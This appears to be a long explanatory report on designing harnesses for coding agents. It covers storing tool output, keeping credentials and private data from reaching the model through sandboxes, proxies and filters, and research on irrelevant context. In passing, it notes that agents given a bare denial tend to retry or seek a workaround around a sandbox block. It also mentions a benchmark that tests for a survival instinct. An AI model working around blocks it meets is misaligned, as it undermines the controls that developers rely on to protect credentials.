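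To search a file, an agent also has to guess the file's wording. McMillan tried storing the schema in TOON, a compact format that models had probably seen little of in training. The files were about 25% smaller than in YAML, a common format, but agents used 38% more tokens on average. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 searches to find something that took 3 in YAML, because it kept trying patterns from formats it knew. Claude Opus 4.5 needed at most four tool calls with the same files. Compressing stored output can therefore add more tokens through extra searches than it saves by shrinking the files.

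Agents may also make little use of storage when it holds results they have already seen. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models on 500 bug reports and 89 command-line tasks, using context limits between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. When the context was nearly full, the harness replaced older tool results with a short notice of how much it had removed. One version discarded the original text, while another stored it and included instructions for recalling it in the notice.

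With a tight context limit of 32,000 tokens, harnesses that shortened the history had a bug-fix rate 35.7 percentage points higher than one that did not, mainly because runs no longer ended when the context overflowed. Being able to recall the removed text had no measurable benefit. The version with recall did better in 15 of 32 comparisons and worse in 14, and on average it scored 0.36 points lower. Across all 64 settings that offered recall, including some that also used summaries, agents never used it in 36. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, used it most. In one setting it recalled text about four times per task and completed three fewer of the 89 tasks than without recall, a difference that could be chance.

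This is weaker evidence against storing new output than it may appear, because the agents had already seen each result before the harness removed it and could have written down what mattered. Both versions of the notice also reminded them that they could read the file again or repeat the command. For a coding agent, reading the file again may even be better than using a stored copy, which doesn't include later edits. But an agent that has seen only the first 10 lines of a 20,000-line result hasn't had a chance to note what matters in the rest. Repeating the command is also a poor substitute for storage if the command takes an hour or if the web page it fetched has since changed.

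A low recall rate in normal use may only mean that ordinary coding tasks seldom require an old result. Curme and Daugherty therefore recommend testing recovery directly. LangChain's tests put a fact early in a conversation, force the harness to summarise it away, and then set a task that the agent can complete only by finding the fact in the stored history, so a failure points to a problem with retrieval.

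## The case for keeping credentials and private data out of tool results

Some text should not reach the model, however a tool delivers it. This includes credentials, which are secrets such as passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system. For example, the online shop's `shop/checkout.py` contains the password for its payment service. Tool results can also contain private data, such as customers' addresses or employees' salaries.

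### What happens to a secret in a tool result

A secret in a tool result can spread even if nobody attacks the agent. The model usually runs on another company's servers, so when the agent reads a file that contains a password, the harness sends the password to those servers with the rest of the file. Running the agent in an isolated environment doesn't prevent this. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that Claude Code sends the model the same text with or without isolation.

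The provider may then keep the text. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company normally keeps Claude Code data from business customers and individual subscribers for 30 days, but it keeps subscribers' data for five years if they let Anthropic train models on it. Business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. When Anthropic's Compliance API captures sessions from an organisation's own machines, the default retention period is six years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

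eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* (2026) raises a further worry, that a password could enter the training data of a future model and another user could extract it. That could only happen to customers who allow training. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic doesn't train on a customer's code or prompts unless the customer has chosen to provide them.

More copies build up on the developer's computer. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session in plain text, for 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file, where many projects keep their passwords and settings, the values will be in the transcript. The programs that connect agents to outside services also keep logs, and Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes logs that hold credentials in plain text, where other software on the machine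 can read them.

The model might also copy the payment password into a new test as a sample value, quote it in a bug report or include it in a command. Claude Code can save a command that the developer approves, along with any key in it. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, published by bdtechtalks, describes live credentials in settings files that developers had published by accident.

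### Putting secrets out of reach

The surest way to protect a secret is to keep it where no tool can return it. This works even if the model makes a mistake or a web page tricks it, because it doesn't depend on software recognising a password or on the model following an instruction. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to isolate workloads, restrict network access and protect credentials, because code that an agent writes can use whatever its environment contains.

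A scope limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, on which files, records or services a tool can reach. A harness might confine its file tools to the project folder, or block particular paths within it. In Claude Code, a developer can add a "deny" rule for `.env`. The harness checks the rule before it runs a tool, and according to Anthropic, nothing in the prompt changes what it allows.

An agent that can run programs needs a stronger limit, because a program can open files without going through the harness's file tools. In a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limit on every program. Joshi describes two kinds. One allows access to everything except listed paths, so it works with most software but protects only those paths. The other blocks everything except listed paths, which is stronger but can break ordinary functions such as connecting to a database.

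Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a Linux sandbox in which commands can access only listed folders. If a command tries to open a login file elsewhere, it gets the message "No such file or directory". This protects the login but puts a false statement in the agent's context. The agent can't tell a hidden file from a missing one, so it may tell the developer that nobody has set up the login. Joshi recommends telling the agent who or what refused the action and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround.

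A tool that searches company records can run with the permissions of the person asking, so that it returns only documents this person could already open. One employee's agent then won't find another's salary. A tool that logs in with a single powerful account for everyone lacks this protection. Even with individual permissions, many people can open far more than their current task requires, and all of it could still reach the model provider.

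Secrets in a known location are easier to block than secrets that only have a suggestive name. Cloud logins and keys for remote computers normally sit in fixed folders outside any project. Joshi thinks a harness should hide these from every tool in every mode, although Joshi's own harness does not yet do so. A project's `.env` file is harder to protect, because its passwords may leak if the agent can read it, but the project's own tests may stop working if nothing can. The post on eve.gd raises the same objection to locking the file with ordinary file permissions.

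#### Letting an agent use a key it never holds

A separate credential service can avoid this trade-off. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* recommends running a proxy, a program that relays network requests, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request.

Claude Code's sandbox can hide credentials from the model with a feature called masking. Suppose `scripts/replay_orders.py` has to fetch the day's orders from the payment service. The harness gives the script a random placeholder instead of the real key, and the script includes it in its request. The proxy checks that the request is going to an approved site, then swaps in the real key. If the script crashes and prints all its settings, the model sees only the placeholder. Varlock, which makes a similar product, lists Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox among other tools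 that supply credentials at the network boundary.

The proxy has to decrypt each request to make the swap, which takes extra setup. Some requests to Amazon's cloud contain a signature calculated from the secret key. The proxy can recalculate most of these signatures but not those for streaming uploads, so Anthropic warns that such uploads fail when the key is masked. By default, the proxy will send each key to every site the sandbox allows, so a developer should specify which sites may receive it.

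Masking keeps the key secret but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. An agent that can send requests through the proxy can still cancel orders if the key permits that. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent gets only a limited credential for GitHub. According to Anthropic, a proxy checks this credential and what the agent is trying to do before attaching the real GitHub token. For example, it checks that the agent is changing only the permitted branch.

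Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that limiting each credential to what the task needs is the main way to control the damage if it is exposed. Short expiry also limits the damage. If a token works for one hour and a transcript containing it is kept for 30 days, the copy is useless after the first hour.

A person can also approve each use of a credential. A post on eve.gd, archived by Rogue Scholar, describes a password manager that provides a `.env` file without writing it to disk. Each attempt to read the file triggers a request, which the author approves by touching a physical security key. The author can let the shop's test server read the file and refuse when the agent is only scanning the folder, but admits that confusion is still possible.

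None of these credential services protects private data in the responses. If the payment service returns customers' names and addresses, the proxy passes them on, and any that the script prints enter the context.

### Filtering what passes

The agent has to read `shop/checkout.py` to fix the bug, so scope limits can't keep the password in that file from the model. A sensitive-content filter scans each tool result before the model sees it and deletes or masks anything that looks like a secret or personal data. The best argument for filtering is that secrets turn up in places nobody would think to block, such as error messages and old bug reports.

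For a coding agent, a placeholder such as `[PASSWORD_1]` is usually better than deletion because it still shows that the code sets a password there. If the filter always uses the same placeholder for the same secret, the agent can also detect when two files share it. The harness has to restore the real value whenever the agent rewrites the file. Otherwise the agent will save the placeholder as the password, and code that uses the password will stop working.

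*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks an agent's code for credentials before deployment, and a filter for tool results can use the same methods. The scanner first looks for more than 40 known credential formats, such as the prefixes some services put at the start of their keys. It then discards strings that don't look random enough and gives less weight to matches in test and example files, where fake keys are common.

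#### Why randomness is a poor sign of a secret

The usual measure of how random a string looks is its Shannon entropy per character. If $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The string `xxxxxxxx` scores 0 because it has only one distinct character. The common placeholder `changeme` scores 2.75. A long random hexadecimal key contains each of the 16 possible characters (0 to 9 and a to f) about equally often, so its score approaches $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits.

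Entropy can't distinguish a random hexadecimal key from a commit hash, the harmless identifier that the version-control system Git gives to each saved version of a project, because it depends only on how often each character occurs. Commit hashes usually have 40 hexadecimal digits, spread as evenly as those of a random key. At that length, both average about 3.7 bits per character, below the maximum of 4, because 40 random digits rarely include every character equally often. Even the predictable string `0123456789abcdef` scores the full 4 bits, since each character occurs exactly once.

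Short passwords can go unmasked because a string of $n$ characters can't score more than $\log_2 n$ bits. An eight-character password scores at most 3 bits, however random it is. A filter that masks everything above 3.5 bits would therefore miss every eight-character password, while masking most commit hashes, which the agent may need to find out when a bug appeared.

Context rules help with both problems. A filter can leave a string alone if the word "commit" comes before it, and mask even a short one if the code assigns it to a variable called `password`.

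#### How often a good filter fails

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 security problems in its developers' test set (95% recall) and raised six false alarms (87% precision). Only 12 of the 42 problems involved credentials. One of the two problems the tool missed was a credential in a Markdown file, a format that agents often read because programmers use it for documentation.

Even 95% recall leaves a substantial risk when there are several secrets. If a result contains three, and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses at least one is

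$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. With 20 secrets, it is 64%. Real misses are often not independent, because secrets in the same unusual format tend to get past a filter together. If the filter always caught either all three or none, the chance of a miss would be only 5%, but each miss would expose all of them.

False alarms are a problem because secrets are rare. Suppose that one string in 10,000 is a secret and that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless strings. Among a million strings, there are 100 secrets, and the filter catches 95. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless strings, so the share of its alerts that are real is

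$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. To make half its alerts real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Agent Audit's much higher precision comes from a test set with many problems packed into 22 samples, so it doesn't indicate how the scanner would perform on ordinary tool results.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. A person reviewing every alert would probably soon stop paying attention. A filter that masks whatever it flags would hide about ten harmless strings for each secret in a result of 10,000 strings. The agent could still complete many tasks, unless one of those ten was the value it was looking for.

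Developers also have to decide what happens when a filter finds nothing. Claude Code can mask just the secret part of a settings file, using a pattern that the developer supplies. If the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the unmasked file by default. This makes sense if the file may not contain a secret, but Anthropic recommends blocking the file if it might contain one that the pattern could miss.

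Personal data is harder to detect than keys. Pattern matching can find email addresses and card numbers, but it can't distinguish a customer named Rose from the flower. For that, a filter needs a classifier, a model trained to label words using the surrounding text. Even a perfect classifier would not determine whether the agent needs the customer's name.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

Which data an agent needs depends on the task. It needs customers' names to write to them, but not to count their orders by city. It may also need to see a credential. If the payment service rejects the shop's key because somebody lost the last character when pasting it, an agent that can read the key might notice that it is too short. The agent can't find the fault if a filter replaces the key with a placeholder or a sandbox hides the file that contains it.

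People who favour leaving the decision to the model argue that only the model has enough context to determine what the task needs. A developer can instruct it not to open files that contain secrets without a good reason and never to repeat a secret, and the company that makes the model can train it to behave this way. An instruction takes a few seconds to write and applies to every tool. It can also cover secrets that no pattern would match, such as a note that the alarm code is the owner's birthday. This protection may also improve with each new model, whereas someone has to keep a list of key formats up to date.

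*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming and concluded that most defences rely on a model's judgement. Claude Code, for example, has an "auto" mode in which a separate model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Soldani, sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in this mode by default. The reviewing model approves or blocks actions but doesn't remove secrets from their results.

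The main weakness of relying on the model's judgement is that the model may receive a secret before it can judge whether it should. It can decide not to open `.env` because the name suggests what is probably inside, but nothing about the name `shop/checkout.py` suggests a password. By the time the model can recognise the password, the harness has already sent it to the provider, and the transcript will contain it too. The model can then only avoid repeating it. A smaller model on the developer's computer could check the text before it leaves, but it would need to know enough about the task to judge what the agent needs.

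The model may also fail to follow the instruction. Soldani writes that a line in the project's instruction file telling Claude not to read secrets states a preference but does not enforce it, and that believing otherwise is the most common misconception among new users. The eve.gd post describes trying such instructions before turning to the password manager. The case for leaving the judgement to the model is therefore stronger for private data that the task may require than for a login file that the agent never needs to read.

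### What the controls in Claude Code cover

A product can combine all three approaches. The table shows how Claude Code does so, based on Anthropic's documentation and, for environment variables, on Soldani's November 2026 summary of it. Environment variables are settings a program receives when it starts, and they often include keys.

| Control | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
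| Instruction in the project's `CLAUDE.md` file | What the model tries to do | Enforces nothing |
| Deny rule for reading a path | Built-in file tools, and shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading the file | Other programs that open the file, unless the sandbox is on |
| Sandbox: block a credential | Shell commands and the programs they start | Built-in file tools, and other programs that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox |
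| Sandbox: mask a credential | The same commands, which get a placeholder (on macOS, a masked file is simply unreadable) | The same gaps; approved sites still receive the real key |
| Removal of secrets from environment variables | Every program that Claude Code starts | Files, GitHub tokens, and secrets whose name and value both look ordinary |
| Sandbox: list of approved sites | Where shell commands can connect | The built-in web tools, and anything the model reads |
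| GitHub proxy in cloud sessions | The user's GitHub token | Secrets inside the project itself |
| Redaction of shared transcripts | Known key formats in transcripts that a user agrees to share after a survey | Everything the harness sends to the model during the session |

Several of these controls do nothing until someone configures them. The sandbox on a developer's own machine is off by default. Turning it on limits where commands can write and connect, but unless the developer also changes its settings, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block.

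Claude Code applies a rule that denies reading a file to both its built-in file tools and its sandbox, but it doesn't apply the sandbox's own file rules to the built-in tools. If neither the agent nor its commands need a file, a deny rule with the sandbox on therefore protects it more fully than a sandbox rule alone. University of Vermont guidance recommends a deny rule for any path that Claude should never touch.

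Local programs that connect Claude Code to outside services still run with the developer's full access. To restrict them too, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox software. Soldani suggests testing any such setup by asking the agent to read a made-up secret, checking which control blocks the attempt, and then searching the transcript for the secret's value.

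### Result caps as a privacy measure

Capping the number of search results usually reduces how many secrets a model reads, because it reads less text. If a search has 1,200 matches in random order and one contains a password, a cap of 50 lowers the chance that the password reaches the model from 100% to about 4%.

But the cap removes harmless matches at the same rate, so the share of secrets in what the model reads stays the same on average. Agents also search many times. After 20 different searches like this one, each with results in its own random order, there is a 57% chance that at least one has returned a password. The agent can also narrow its query or ask for the next part of the list, which caps often encourage.

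Ranking search results can increase the risk of exposing secrets. If an agent searches for `payment_password`, a search tool that lists definitions first will put the line containing the password at the top. Secrets are also short, so length limits may not remove them. A ten-line `.env` file is far below Claude Code's cap of 25,000 tokens and may fit even within langchain-core's 500 characters.

If a harness both caps the length of tool results and filters out secrets, it should run the filter first. A cap can cut off part of a key, and the filter may miss the rest. Filtering first also keeps secrets out of any full copy that the harness saves to a file, where the agent could otherwise find them later.

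A tool can protect privacy more by choosing which fields to return than by limiting the number of results. If an order search returns only order numbers, discount codes and totals, customers' addresses stay out of the context whether the search finds five orders or 5,000.

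## How much irrelevant text still misleads models

Developers who want tools to return short results think excess text makes agents less accurate as well as wasting money. Early support came from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that one irrelevant sentence in a maths problem could substantially lower accuracy. In the same year, *Lost in the Middle* reported that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long context than when it was near either end.

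A small test by Dai and colleagues compares the effects of adding useless passages and moving the useful one in LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. The model answered 43.2% of factual questions correctly when given a passage containing the answer. Adding nine useless passages lowered this to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on where the useful one stood. The extra text lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the position of the useful passage changed it by about 4. With only useless passages, the model scored 8.0%, compared with 23.6% with no passages at all. Current models are far stronger, so their results may differ.

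### Random and hard distractors

A random distractor has nothing to do with the task, like a licence notice at the top of a file the agent is debugging. A hard distractor resembles the text that would help, like the shop's abandoned checkout file, which looks like the live one. Search tools are especially likely to return hard distractors because they select text that resembles the query. Long logs and whole files contain more random distractors.

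*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds with a benchmark called NoisyBench, which has 2,766 questions and tasks from 11 existing datasets. Three datasets require finding facts in documents, and three test logic, mathematics and science. Three more test for social bias or unwanted tendencies such as a survival instinct, and the last two require using tools to handle customer-service requests. Each model was given every item in four ways: alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor.

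The document datasets already included hard distractors. For the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text that looked relevant but didn't help. Lee and colleagues then used a model to check that no distractor changed the correct answer or gave it away, and discarded 2.7% of the items.

They report a drop of "up to 80%", but that figure depends heavily on how they averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

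$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate a harmonic mean. The 80% drop comes from the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. Its score on the retail customer-service tasks fell from an already low 10.2 to 0.8, and the 0.8 alone accounts for 72% of the sum of reciprocals. The model's ordinary average fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

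Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell from 77.8 to 48.0, and its ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0. This table shows the ordinary averages for all seven models.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
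| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Even on this gentler measure, the models scored 21% to 45% below their clean scores with hard distractors and 8% to 25% below with random documents.

The losses vary widely by dataset and model. Five of the 11 datasets account for 86% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses from hard distractors. On MultihopRAG, where a question requires facts from several documents, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0, but on competition mathematics it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. With the same distractors, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 on MultihopRAG, so a developer can't infer from one model's results how well another will perform.

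Lee and colleagues also claim that random text can make a model misaligned, and cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias. In their table, however, 60.5 is the score with hard distractors, and the score with random documents is 90.0.

The study's scoring rule probably hides some of the damage distractors do to an agent that tries only once. On most datasets, a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, and models got eight attempts unless the original benchmark set a different number. A model that is right half the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time, so a distractor could cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 50% and barely change its score. The two customer-service datasets instead require every attempt to succeed, so occasional failures lower the score more there.

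Lee and colleagues gave the models tools, such as a document retriever and a calculator, to test them as agents. The tools raised scores on clean input, but with any of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. They suggest that the agents trusted the distractors, carried early mistakes into later steps, and made misguided tool calls that brought in more irrelevant text. This explanation fits the fact that an agent's own earlier sentences stay in its context, but the scores alone don't establish it.

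### When the right text is missing

How much a hard distractor misleads a model may depend on whether the right text is also present. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisleadQA* with 959 multiple-choice questions and passages that were true but about the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 might come with the correct figure for 2016.

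One study tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions each model could answer without help. When given only a passage about the wrong year, place or entity, the models switched to the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases. When the right passage was also included, they did so in only 0.9%. False statements are a more serious problem. *DRNOISE* reports that a single misleading document lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66.0 to 87.7 points.

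The shop's `archive/checkout_2023.py` is a distractor of this true but inapplicable kind, because it accurately records how the shop calculated totals in 2023. An agent that opens both checkout files has a good chance of noticing which one is live, but one that sees only the archive has nothing to compare it with. This complicates the case for short results, because a cap that removes the right file and leaves its lookalikes could do more harm than returning every match. The capped search that Petrova and colleagues tested often missed the right file.

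Asking the model to check whether a passage applies is only a partial remedy. In a separate test, the models recognised 62.4% of the inapplicable passages. Even on the questions where they recognised the mismatch, they chose the wrong answer suggested by the passage 20.3% of the time when it was the only one provided. Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages, mainly because the models declined far more often. The instruction lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so an agent that can reason first may do better.

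### Training models to pick out what helps

Lee and colleagues tried several ways of making models more resistant to distractors. A prompt for finding information in large collections of text made little difference, and neither did three methods that automatically rewrite prompts or keep organised notes for the model. These methods also use language models, so noise can confuse them, and they sometimes discarded information the task needed. Training the models to imitate good answers usually made them worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones.

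Reinforcement learning worked better. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and learns from the rewards its attempts earn. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by remembering or guessing the answer instead of finding the helpful information. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, called the Rationale-Aware Reward. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it considers helpful into a marked section. A second model compares this with the information known to be helpful and gives the reward if they match.

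The table shows the results with hard distractors, again as ordinary averages. The Qwen models start from different scores here than in the first table, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

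For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers. The second reward added two to three points for each model. Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake. The 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6, not the printed 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. They also say the training improved performance on clean input, so part of each gain may come from a better model overall rather than better filtering.

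*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a larger effect from training examples alone. Irrelevant documents originally lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%, but by 10% after training on question-and-answer examples that included irrelevant text. This was a base model, not yet trained to be an assistant, so it may have had fewer skills to lose than the models Lee and colleagues fine-tuned. The result gives developers who prefer to rely on the model's judgement some reason to expect further improvement.

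### Long text with nothing in it

Adding distractors also makes the context longer, and length might do harm by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting filler between the facts needed to solve a short problem and the question. The problems covered school mathematics, general knowledge, programming and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

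The researchers first used essays as filler and checked separately whether the model could still repeat the original problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, about as many as without filler. But it used the text less well, and its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

With blank spaces in place of the essays, Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task, and Mistral-7B lost 30 on the mathematics problems. Even when the facts came at the end, directly before the question, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

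In another version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Llama's score on the addition task still dropped from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. Diluted attention can't explain this drop, because masked tokens take no attention from others. But the filler still put the facts far from the question, and they suspect that training had left the models poorly prepared for such distances.

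No single version removed both possible causes. Masking still left the facts far from the question, while moving them next to the question left thousands of spaces for the model to attend to. "Length alone" may therefore refer to two separate problems, but either is a reason for developers to keep results short.

Stronger models were much less affected. With 30,000 spaces, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.0 lost more than 7 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini gained 6.2 on the mathematics problems. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge but only 6 on mathematics, so the large drop is probably peculiar to that model on that task.

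A simple remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It improved GPT-4o's results on another benchmark by up to 4 points. A helper agent that returns only a short report offers the main agent a similar benefit, as long as it finds the right facts.

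### Stable averages, unstable answers

Adding meaningless text barely changes newer models' average scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark. The largest loss among the eight models tested was 5.9 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on factual questions.

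Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the average did. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, and corrected for chance variation. Some questions became harder and others easier, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. On the 10% of questions with the largest drops, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and Mistral Large 3's fell by about 50 points on three of the four benchmarks.

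The questions that became harder for one model had almost nothing in common with those that became harder for another, so a developer could hardly predict which would be affected. Shortening the text didn't fully solve the problem, because even ten made-up tokens caused some changes. For GPT-5.5, the worst-hit questions stopped getting harder after about 100 tokens.

An agent makes many decisions in one run, and one changed answer can send it to the wrong file. But the effect on agents is probably smaller than in these tests, because Zhang and colleagues ran them with the models' reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Even a little reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, though raising the effort from medium to high brought no further improvement on the worst-affected questions.

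Lee and colleagues, by contrast, had warned that more reasoning can hurt in noisy contexts, because models in NoisyBench reasoned for longer and scored lower when a distractor was more similar to the question. But similar distractors may have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors. Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning effort directly, so their results are better evidence about its effect, at least for meaningless text.

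### What irrelevant text does inside a model

Irrelevant text can lower the score a model gives the right answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, give the example of a model completing "The capital of Germany is". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Adding the sentence "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before the prompt lowered the score for "Berlin" by 2.3. That cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth, relative to any token whose score stays the same. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, only slightly more.

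Researchers traced how information moved through five open models to find the cause. The irrelevant sentence did not erase the model's information about Germany, but some attention heads copied information about computers to the position where the model predicts the next word. Other heads, which select text of the right type, such as the name of a city, mostly did not attend to the irrelevant sentence.

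A small group of attention heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence about computers. They then added more support for words about computers and less for "Berlin", the right answer. Most of the lost support came from the heads' weaker attention to the question, rather than from the computer sentence directly reducing support for "Berlin".

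This suggested a remedy, which Kukreja and colleagues tested in four models. In each, they blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added context when the model predicts its next word. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same heads on four other tasks, including the maths test by Shi and colleagues. On average, blocking them recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful text. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 30.5%, because the larger group included some that the models also used to read helpful text.

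Another intervention replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a run without the distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, so the damage is almost entirely reversible. An agent can't use this method, since it would first have to know which text was irrelevant.

Blocking the ten heads requires access to the model's internals and a way to mark which tokens are added context, though it doesn't require a clean run. A developer who uses Claude or GPT through the provider's interface can't access those internals. Kukreja and colleagues tested blocking only on base models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may handle irrelevant text differently.

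### How far the older results apply

The strongest evidence about newer agents comes from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten models in OpenAI's Codex harness on 25 professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks involving ordinary software. They made 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. They changed the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. For example, they might add the history of an unrelated login bug to a coding task.

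| Model | Professional tasks: original | Professional tasks: altered | Software tasks: original | Software tasks: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

These results mix all three kinds of alteration, so irrelevant text accounts for only part of the losses. Each model attempted every original task only once, and each of the 25 tasks is worth four points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

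Xu and colleagues compared the kinds of alteration in five other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. On the professional tasks, irrelevant information did more damage than missing or incorrect information, but on the software tasks, missing information did the most. Depending on the task, cutting too much information can therefore do as much harm as cutting too little.

Tran and Saparov (2026) found in *GraphNIAH* that the type of filler made no reliable difference to how well eight models did, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to work out whether a chain of citations connected two scientific papers. The filler was code, essays, books, Wikipedia articles or citation records from an unconnected group of papers. The unconnected citation records should have been the most distracting because they resemble the useful text.

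This result is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the models often failed for a reason that removing the filler wouldn't fix. On yes-or-no questions with paths of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing and mostly answered "no". Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching too early, even though the text contains all the facts they need.

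Even some small open models can now solve simpler reasoning problems despite a lot of irrelevant text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to four-step logic problems. Most models remained stable with 32 extra rules, and several, including Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes with 128. However, DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

Random or empty text caused large losses in older models, but the same should therefore not be expected of the best recent models, whose average scores barely change. It is less clear how far the losses that NoisyBench found from hard distractors still apply. The newer tests either mix distractors with other faults or use tasks that the models fail even without distractors, and none repeats NoisyBench on a recent model. The newest models tested in these experiments are from the generation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Wang and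 colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only to help build and check their questions.

The older results are still a useful warning about small models, which many harnesses use to read web pages or summarise long output cheaply. A distractor that wouldn't mislead the main model could still mislead the smaller one, and the main model would then see only the mistaken summary.

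## Whether agents look for what a limited result leaves out

A cap on search results reduces the irrelevant text an agent reads, but it can also remove the one file the agent needs and leave only similar ones. This does little harm if the agent notices that results are missing and requests them. Many tools support this through pagination, which means returning a long result in parts and sending each later part only if the agent asks for it.

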